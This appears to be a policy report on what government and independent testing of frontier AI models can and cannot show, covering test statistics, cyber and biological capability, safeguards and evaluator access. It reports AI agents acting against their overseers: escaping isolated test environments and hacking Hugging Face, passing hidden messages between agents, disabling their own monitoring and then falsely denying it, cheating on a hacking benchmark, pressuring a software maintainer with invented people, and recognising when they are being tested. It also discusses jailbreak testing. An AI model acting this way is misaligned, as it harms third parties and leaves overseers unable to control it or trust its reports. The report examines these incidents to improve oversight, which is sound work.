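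GPT-5.5 matched the first version's result exactly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some sceptics cited GPT-5.5's similar scores on a range of cyber benchmarks as a reason to doubt Anthropic's alarm about Mythos. Similar scores show that the ability was not unique to Anthropic, but they do not make it less dangerous.

A low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can try again. At 30% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. At 11%, the bottom of the range, it is about 69%. These figures assume that failed attempts do not alert anyone, which is more realistic for the undefended test network than for a bank's network.

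Test results with no failures need the same care. Suppose the Canadian institute had run 20 invented conversations in which a user described plans for a shooting, and ChatGPT had given no practical help in any of them. The highest failure rate that fits this result, at 95% confidence, is the one at which 20 clean conversations in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

ChatGPT might therefore still help in up to about 14% of similar conversations. To bring the limit below 1%, the institute would need 299 conversations without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to conversations like the ones it had invented. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in all settings.

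A model that solves a task once will often solve it again, so repeating a task adds less information than testing a new one. When the UK institute compared open and closed models in July, each model made five attempts at each of 70 tasks, but those 350 attempts were not 350 separate pieces of evidence. In its trends report, the institute accounts for this by treating each task as one observation. It calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the model's success rates across tasks by the square root of the number of tasks. If the standard deviation were 0.4, the margin of error on 70 tasks would be about 9 percentage points either way. Only eight of the 70 were expert-level tasks, and with the same standard deviation, the margin on those alone would be about 28 points.

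NIST argues in AI 800-3 that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to analyse results. Ministers can ask how many tasks and attempts a percentage is based on, and what range of true rates would fit the result, without needing to check the formula.

### Cyber attack

The UK institute estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. This range combines results from two tests. On the 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the simulated corporate network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

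The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Price is another concern. A full attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, although extra attempts would not help with a step that DeepSeek can never complete.

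The gap did not widen with the next major Chinese release. On 23 July, a few days before Moonshot AI was due to release Kimi K3's weights, the British and American bodies published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, one more than Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was then about five months old, so the gap was within the range the UK institute had just reported. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once, about three months after a model first did so.

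The two bodies also gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser and asked it to write programs exploiting them. It never achieved the most serious outcome, which was running its own code on the target. The leading models did so for an average of 20 flaws. If the 41 flaws are typical of similar ones, Kimi K3's true success rate could still be up to about 7%.

The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards for this comparison, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The scores therefore compare what the models can do rather than what a criminal could get from each one, since a customer of the American companies would also have to get past the safeguards that were switched off.

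A developer's own figures can differ greatly from a safety institute's. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports the US centre's April 2026 tests of the model on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's figures put the model level with American ones released about two months earlier, but the centre estimated that it was about eight months behind.

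| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

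DeepSeek came close to or beat Opus 4.6 on the science and mathematics questions in the table. It fell well behind on PortBench, which the centre built and keeps private, and on the puzzles, which few outsiders have seen. One likely reason is that developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Another is that the private tests measure different skills. Having its own unpublished tasks lets an institute check a developer's scores in a way that repeating the public tests would not.

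The centre combined the nine benchmarks using item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. It estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, assuming that the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)). It converted the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by about ten. DeepSeek scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks on which DeepSeek had an even chance.

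The US centre has a mission to promote American AI, so its verdict on a Chinese competitor deserves a close look. Its method addresses much of this concern. The centre chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, ran the model on cloud computers with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that the model was working properly. DeepSeek was also behind in the UK institute's tests, though by five months on the short cyber tasks. Both estimates can be right, because the US one covers five subjects and the UK one covers only cyber.

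### Chemical and biological help

An institute cannot responsibly ask volunteers to make a weapon, so it tests knowledge and laboratory skills that a weapon-maker would also need. For its trends report, the UK institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than the biology experts in relative terms, or about 61% (0.38 × 1.6), so they still got many of the questions wrong.

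A model that scores well on questions may not help a beginner, so researchers run uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. The institute asked non-experts to write plans for a virology experiment. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are easy to misread as chances. If 5% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 20% of the group with a model succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the figure for the group with a model would be about 54%. A minister would need the actual success rates to know how many more people could do the task with a model.

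A feasible plan may also fail when a beginner carries it out. The institute tested some AI-written plans in a laboratory and found that they could work. In separate internal studies, novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This correlation is weaker evidence than the comparison with the internet group, because more determined people may both use the model more and work more carefully.

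The institute withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat these tests and have to trust the institute's judgement more than they do for cyber tasks.

### Autonomous action

Tests of autonomy measure how much a model can do without a person guiding it. On the UK institute's software tasks that would take a human expert an hour or more, the best models completed under 5% in late 2023 and over 40% by mid-2025. The institute also tested skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, such as passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power. The best score on 11 of these tests rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. The tasks were simplified, and models did worst on the later stages, when they had to install themselves on a new computer and stay there.

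Those figures are already old. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate it would grow almost sixfold in a year, compared with less than threefold under the institute's previous estimate of a doubling every eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. It is unclear by how much, because the institute had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the results establish only a minimum for its ability.

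Testing whether a model could take a harmful action does not show whether it *would* do so on its own, and the UK institute got some of its most striking evidence on the second question by accident. In July 2026 it ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models, with open internet access and developers' filters switched off. The institute disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026) that agents in 10 of the runs went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

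Nine of the 10 runs involved Mythos 5, and those nine were about 21% of the 43 runs with that model. It would be wrong to put a Wilson interval around this figure because the formula assumes that each attempt is independent, and one agent left messages and accounts on a public website that later agents found and used. The institute had also set up some of the tasks wrongly, so that the agents believed they could not succeed within the rules, and it had not told them to leave real people alone. The incident proves that the behaviour can happen, but it is poor evidence of how often it would happen elsewhere.

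The institute has since tightened its control of internet access and is adding live monitoring of its tests. It also built a simulation of this kind of attack, and in September it reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in the simulation more often than OpenAI's previous models did. OpenAI's own tests found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 to break security and safety restrictions overall. The two results could both be correct, since a model can improve overall and get worse at one thing. A minister who had only the company's summary would not have known to ask about the increase in unauthorised attacks.

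### Strength of safeguards

To test safeguards, experts act as attackers and try to make the system give answers that the developer's rules forbid. They usually look for a universal jailbreak, which works for many different harmful requests. The UK institute had found one in every system it had tested by December 2025, so it measures how much expert effort it takes to break a system rather than whether it can be done.

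The time needed to defeat the protections against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. This is a big improvement, but each figure comes from one team's attack on one model, and another team might have been much faster or slower. The improvement also applies only to biology, which companies defend most heavily. The institute often found it far easier to get forbidden answers on other subjects. Across a range of models, it found almost no link between general ability and resistance to attack, so a developer cannot assume that a more capable model will be safer.

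When the institute tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it took six hours to find a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. The published result therefore describes an earlier version of the safeguards.

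A failure rate that sounds low can be high enough for a patient attacker. If a safeguard fails 2% of the time, the chance that it fails at least once in 100 independent attempts is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%

Attempts are rarely independent in practice. Someone who repeats nearly the same request may fail every time, while someone who learns from each refusal may have a better than 87% chance of success. If the company bans the account after 10 attempts, the attacker's chance falls to about 18%, unless the attacker opens another account.

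The testers' level of access affects what a safeguard test measures. In its 2025 work with OpenAI, the UK institute had the company's account bans switched off so that testers could keep going. This helped them find weaknesses more quickly, but a real attacker, who could be banned, would have had a harder time. OpenAI reports that by the end of the work, finding a universal jailbreak set off so many warnings that the company would probably have banned the person before they found one. A full test would include one part with the bans off to find weaknesses and another with the bans on to see whether an attacker could reach those weaknesses.

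### Persuasion

To test how persuasive a model is, researchers have to measure its effect on people. In the UK institute's main study, which involved more than 76,000 people, participants gave their views on a political issue, discussed it with a model and then gave their views again. The researchers compared the change in their views with the change in a control group.

Larger models changed people's minds more, but extra training in persuasion had a greater effect than size, and small open models trained this way could match much bigger ones. The researchers could establish this only because they were free to retrain the open models. Tests of products on sale would not have shown how persuasive a campaign could make a cheap model. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

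In separate trials, the institute compared people who researched political issues with a chatbot and people who searched the internet. Both groups ended up believing more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount. These participants were looking for information, whereas the main study tested models' attempts to persuade, so its results do not mean that chatbots are already misleading voters.

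Persuasion studies need little secret knowledge, so a university could run one without a government's help. But they are hard to fit into a pre-release test. The 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 gave the US centre enough time to run a simulated network attack many times, but probably not enough to recruit thousands of people, question them and analyse their answers.

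## What testing a model does not reveal

Testing ChatGPT would not have revealed why OpenAI did not call the police in June 2025 about the user who later committed the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees debated the case and that the company's leaders decided not to contact the police. Those leaders would have faced the same decision even if ChatGPT had refused every violent request.

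Testing a model shows how it responds to inputs the tester chooses. Reviewing a company's procedures requires finding out what its staff knew, what rules they had and how they applied them. Governments set up safety institutes mainly to test models, so an institute can do excellent work without answering a minister's question about procedures.

The case also raised a question about the model. Vennavally-Rao describes Mother Jones' finding that ChatGPT told the shooter why OpenAI had flagged the first account, then advised on wording violent requests to avoid detection. A tester could look for that fault by holding similar conversations. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) used a similar method on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, with long adversarial conversations in English and French covering six of the seven harms in a Canadian online safety bill. The Centre for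 Media, Technology and Democracy, which published the audit, reports that roughly one attack in three ended with a chatbot producing harmful content or helping to produce it. Claude refused every version, Gemini supplied harmful content, and ChatGPT fell in between. A minister could not learn from these results whether staff at any of the companies would notice such a conversation or what they would do about it.

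### What a reviewer of police referrals would need

| Evidence | What it could establish | Does it contain users' personal information? |
|---|---|---|
| Written criteria, including old versions | The standard that staff had to apply on a given day | No |
| A sample of past decisions | Whether staff applied the standard consistently | Yes |
| Error rates | How often staff clear dangerous users or refer harmless ones | Not if OpenAI gives only totals |
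| Staffing records | How long staff spend on a case, which languages they read and who can overrule them | No |
| Logs of repeat accounts | When a banned user came back and whether the software noticed | Yes |

A reviewer would need the old criteria because OpenAI has described its June 2025 threshold in two ways. According to the Journal, a spokeswoman said a referral required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. In her letter to Solomon, O'Leary wrote of "credible and imminent planning". Someone who writes about wanting to kill classmates may be a serious risk without planning anything in the chat, so the wording could have determined whether OpenAI referred the case. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the later process, in which the most worrying cases get a deeper investigation under "structured criteria". The company did not publish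 those criteria or any error rates.

The sample of past decisions should include cases that OpenAI dismissed, because any missed threats would be there. Outside experts should judge each case without knowing what OpenAI decided or what the user did later, because warning signs look more obvious after a shooting. The sample must also be large or well chosen. If 1 in 100 users who were banned but not reported should have been reported to the police, a random sample of 100 such users would include none of those cases about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Reviewers could improve their chances of finding one by sampling more of the cases that the software scored as most dangerous.

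OpenAI already publishes comparable totals on other subjects. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026 and 126,597 reports that the company made to the American clearing house for child exploitation cases. The page has no count of violent users whom OpenAI referred to the police on its own initiative.

Some questions require interviews. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports allegations that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, rejected recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. A written procedure might assign the decision to safety staff without showing who made it in practice. To find out, a reviewer would have to question the people involved and compare their answers with messages they wrote at the time.

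### Privacy law, skills and standing

Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000) allows a company to disclose personal information without a user's consent only for reasons listed in the act. For example, a company may share information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, or tell a government body about a crime that it reasonably believes someone is about to commit. These exceptions allow a company to warn the police, but they do not obviously allow it to give old conversations to an institute that wants to check the company's judgement.

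Two other exceptions come closer to allowing disclosure. A company may disclose information for statistics or scholarly research if the research cannot be done without it, consent is impracticable and the company informs the Privacy Commissioner first. But a review meant to hold one company to account may not count as research. A company may also disclose information to a government body that requests it to administer or enforce a law and identifies its "lawful authority", but the Canadian institute has no obvious statute to cite. The shooter's death does not yet allow disclosure of her conversations either, because the act's exception for old records starts 20 years after a person's death or 100 years after the record's creation, whichever comes first.

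OpenAI could remove names from the files, though a long conversation about someone's family, school and town may still identify them. The criteria, totals and staffing figures don't raise this problem, so privacy is a poor reason for withholding them.

The institute, whose research is on AI systems, would also need people skilled in judging whether a teenager's threat is credible, such as police threat assessors and psychiatrists. A researcher who can break a chatbot's safeguards has no special skill in this.

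Canada's privacy regulators have better legal standing. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* summarises a joint investigation of ChatGPT with the regulators of British Columbia, Alberta and Québec, each acting under its own law. The federal office found the complaint well-founded and conditionally resolved it because of changes OpenAI had made or promised. The investigation covered OpenAI's handling of personal information, not its referrals to the police, but it is a useful precedent for examining a company's practices. To check referrals, the institute could test OpenAI's detection software on invented conversations while a body with legal authority and trained threat assessors re-examined real cases.

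### Models that recognise a test

Tests have limits even for questions about the model itself. They can prevent a bad release. AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped Astra 6.1 in September after the model failed to meet safety standards in the company's own tests. But a good result is harder to trust than a bad one, partly because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere.

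In their February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. If a model would misbehave in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, testers would record a failure rate of 2%. Running 10,000 tests instead of 100 would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 10%.

OpenAI found clear evidence in July 2026 that models can reason about how a test works. Its agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, when some got onto the internet and read the test's research paper and code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating. They came to believe that the grader also checked whether they had used the intended method, so they kept attacking outside systems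 for days. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, and the extra work did not improve their scores. The episode establishes that a model's beliefs about grading can change what it does. It does not prove that models hide bad behaviour from testers, because these agents' beliefs about the test made them behave worse.

Testers respond by making tests more realistic and by reading the model's written reasoning. The UK institute searched past test records for deliberate underperformance and found none, but its search would have missed a model that did not write down its intentions. Testers can also compare behaviour in tests with records of real use. This is easier for a developer than for an institute, since the developer holds the records and the same privacy limits apply.

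### Short testing windows

The US centre had 13 days with GPT-5.6 before its public launch, but some faults take longer to appear. OpenAI's timeline of the July incident begins on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. An agent first reached the internet without permission two weeks later, and agents first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, 60 days after the note. A tester with a few isolated copies of a model for any two weeks of that period would probably have missed how large numbers of agents came to work together.

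Testing can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, a tester who makes 300 attempts has about a 3% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03). A developer that runs the model a million times should expect to see it about 100 times.

Testers can partly make up for lost time by giving models large computing budgets, concentrating on the situations most likely to cause trouble and continuing to test after release. They could also ask for the developer's records. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the prototype behind the incident, it found rising rates of unauthorised communication between agents. An institute that had received a summary of those records in June might have known where to look. But the summary might well have left the problem out, because OpenAI found it after using hindsight to improve its monitors.

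### Changes to the product after release

A test result applies to the version tested, and companies keep changing their products. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that it had improved ChatGPT's ability to recognise warning signs across long conversations. If it had, a test from early in the year might make the later product look worse than it was. A change that made a chatbot less cautious would be more dangerous, because officials would be relying on a favourable result that no longer held.

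One model can behave differently in different products. Steel and colleagues tested the API version separately from the consumer website because a company can apply different safeguards to each. An institute that tests only the API version cannot assume that its results apply to a teenager using the website.

The usual remedy is to test again, as the US centre did when Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5. For a public product, an institute could run the same conversations every week and investigate any sudden change in the answers. It would have to keep some of the conversations secret and replace them regularly, or the developer could tune the product to pass.

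### Use inside the company before release

Developers use new models internally for months before releasing them, and never release some of them at all. Pre-release testing therefore misses a period in which a model may already be able to do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that month that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it never intended to release.

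OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had reduced their safeguards. The agents were supposed to work separately on computers without internet access. Instead, they left each other messages on a shared software service, got onto the internet through it and began searching other organisations' systems for answers to their test. At Hugging Face, they gained control of several servers and obtained some private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

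People at OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not learn how significant this was. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity, and on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents overloaded the shared service and caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the service, believed it had fixed the problem and resumed work. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents rebuilt the message board two days later by a different method. As in the Canadian case, software raised an alarm and people judged it did not require stronger action.

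Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to the cause. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. Its statement, which it updated until 29 July, mentions contacting Hugging Face, the owners of other affected services and the maker of the faulty software, but no government. Officials may have heard privately, but they could not have learned of OpenAI's role from the public statements until 21 July, about eight weeks after its staff first saw an agent reach the internet without permission. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress were demanding urgent action by mid-August, and that Anthropic's agents had also escaped from internal environments and hacked into companies.

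Government pre-release testing would not have caught this incident, because the prototype had no release date. The UK institute had tested GPT-5.6, which played a smaller part in the incident, and OpenAI cited the results as evidence that such models could sustain long attacks. Officials could therefore have known that such an incident was possible, but not that one was under way.

The most promising voluntary check would have been for OpenAI to monitor its internal tests as closely as its public products. OpenAI wrote in a heading of its technical report that its production safeguards "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". Filters that block hacking would have spoiled the test, but the company could still have run a monitor that only raised alerts. That monitor would have needed to distinguish attacks on the test's targets from attacks on anyone else.

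The alert of 27 June suggests that, besides detection, OpenAI needed a rule that if an agent left its permitted environment, the test would stop until someone outside the research team approved a restart. Such a rule would sometimes halt work over a harmless fault, but it could have stopped the agents in late May. A promise to report such an incident to a safety institute within, say, 72 hours would have brought in people with no stake in finishing the test. Evaluators placed inside the company might have found the messages in its logs, but OpenAI did not agree to this arrangement until November.

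Afterwards, OpenAI locked away the prototype and, according to AFP's *OpenAI to launch new model with 'stronger safeguards' after hack* (2026), paused some model development for two weeks. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report in August, on the same day as OpenAI's. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

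In September OpenAI also promised to publish regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, beginning with six cases, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). AP's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports a later disclosure that agents had interacted with several government sites in unexpected ways. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

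These reports partly fill the gap in testing by giving officials details of real failures that a pre-release test would not have produced. But they came months late, and the Australian government did not hear of the June breach of its Medicare portal until September. OpenAI also chooses what to publish, and it cannot report incidents it failed to detect. In two cases it described on 20 October, agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An outside auditor would therefore need logs that the agents could not alter.

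### Which evidence answers a minister's question

| Question | Evidence to request | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Will the chatbot help someone plan an attack? | Model test, using long conversations on the public product | The company may change the product afterwards |
| Does it teach users how to avoid detection? | Model test | Testers may not think of the wording a real user would try |
| What was the referral threshold in June 2025? | Document review | Staff may have applied it differently |
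| Did staff apply the threshold consistently? | Log audit of past decisions, including dismissed cases | Privacy law restricts access to conversations |
| Did the software flag the shooter's second account? | Log audit | The company may not have kept the records |
| Who decided not to call the police, and why? | Staff interviews, checked against messages from the time | Without legal powers, the reviewer cannot make anyone answer |
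| Is the product on sale the version that the institute tested? | Document review of change records, then a repeat model test | The company decides which changes to record |
| Have agents escaped from an internal test? | Log audit | Agents may have avoided or weakened the monitoring |
| Why did staff let a test continue after an alert? | Staff interviews and a log audit | Staff may defend the decision with hindsight |

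## Reporting the results and getting problems fixed

A tester who finds a fault in a model usually tells the developer privately. The developer repairs the fault, the tester attacks the model again, and the developer may describe the work in its safety report. The institute may also publish an account that leaves out the attack technique. In a voluntary arrangement, the developer can skip any of its own steps.

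### From private notice to repair

Testers first report a jailbreak privately because attackers could use a published one until the developer blocked it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI set out seven principles for outside assessors and asked for time to fix problems before the findings are published. The delay is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit. It is harder to justify for a finding that attackers can't use, such as a model's tendency to deceive its users. Without a time limit, any finding can stay secret for as long as the developer takes to fix the problem.

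The process worked well in 2025, when the US centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI wrote that it fixed both within one business day of the centre's report. The public learned how many flaws there were, what an intruder could have done with them and how quickly OpenAI had acted.

In April 2026, nobody in government confirmed that OpenAI had blocked the universal jailbreak the UK institute found in GPT-5.5, because the institute could not test the final safeguards. OpenAI relied instead on its own campaigns with outside attackers, which it said had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). That claim covers only attacks that somebody had already found and confirmed, whereas the institute would also have looked for new ones.

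Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. The repair may have worked, and nobody has published evidence that it failed. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch until the institute had a working copy of the final safeguards. The US centre tested Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, so governments can practically check a repair.

The public often first reads about outside testing in the developer's safety report. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it includes outside testers' findings in these reports "where possible and relevant". OpenAI decides what is possible and relevant, so a reader cannot tell whether it left out an awkward result.

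Testers can correct this by publishing their own accounts, even if they leave out some material. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before the model's release. METR's published evaluation left out some details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on the interim report. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed these cuts publicly and wrote that none of them affected the conclusions.

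### Who controls publication

The UK institute publishes reports under its own name, including critical ones, but withholds details that would help someone misuse a model. The terms of its testing agreements are not public, so outsiders do not know what a developer can ask it to remove. Some private evaluators have been more open about their terms.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in the company's offices and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. However, the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

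METR had worked under weaker terms before. Anthropic had the right to block or cut *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and the reviewers saw only the company's internal report. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions after the company read their draft.

Anthropic used its redaction rights much more heavily in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

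That is a serious reason, since a description of how one company speeds up its research could help its competitors do the same. But METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of the missing evidence.

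OpenAI made agreements with four assessors a month after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of these terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, has six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's tests for faults such as deception. It has editorial control of its report and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused, but it cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was such a model, so Transluce could find a similar danger and be unable to tell the public. It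 will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

| Arrangement | What the company can remove | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own safety report | Anything | Whatever the developer selects |
| UK institute's report | Terms not public | Results and methods, without dangerous details |
| METR's earlier review for Anthropic | Anything, or the whole review | METR's conclusions, and whether Anthropic made cuts |
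| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Any non-public information | METR's main conclusions, and whether they depend on redacted evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Findings on released models, and what access OpenAI refused |

OpenAI's programme is weaker than what the company first promised. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Sam Altman pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic by bringing in evaluators with employee-level access. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to employee-level access, and safety researchers made the same complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had fallen short of the pledge but credited it with voluntarily choosing credible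 assessors.

A dispute over access followed within three weeks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, covering training, testing and use inside OpenAI. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted this scope as "one part of one model's training". According to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026), OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo might now be unable to reach a firm conclusion.

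Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right about the scope. They know about the dispute partly because Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. A government institute would benefit from the same right, because an unexplained gap in its report could mean that it found nothing, ran out of time or never got access.

### When the tester is worried and the developer is not

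The developer decides whether to release the model, unless a regulator has the legal power to stop it. A tester with concerns can raise them inside the company, publish its findings or tell ministers, who may ask for a delay, as US officials did with GPT-5.6. At OpenAI, Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to executives and then to the board's safety committee, which is independent of OpenAI's managers but still part of the organisation's governance.

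As of early December 2026, no developer was publicly known to have gone ahead with a release that the British or American institute opposed. The clearest public disagreements between a tester and a developer were between METR and Anthropic, over the company's risk reports.

In May METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's case that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The criticism therefore seemed likely to improve Anthropic's argument, though it gave the company no reason to change the model.

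The next disagreement was about whether Anthropic should have raised an alarm. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this view on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. Anthropic may have heard it privately much sooner, but by then it was of little use to the public as an early warning.

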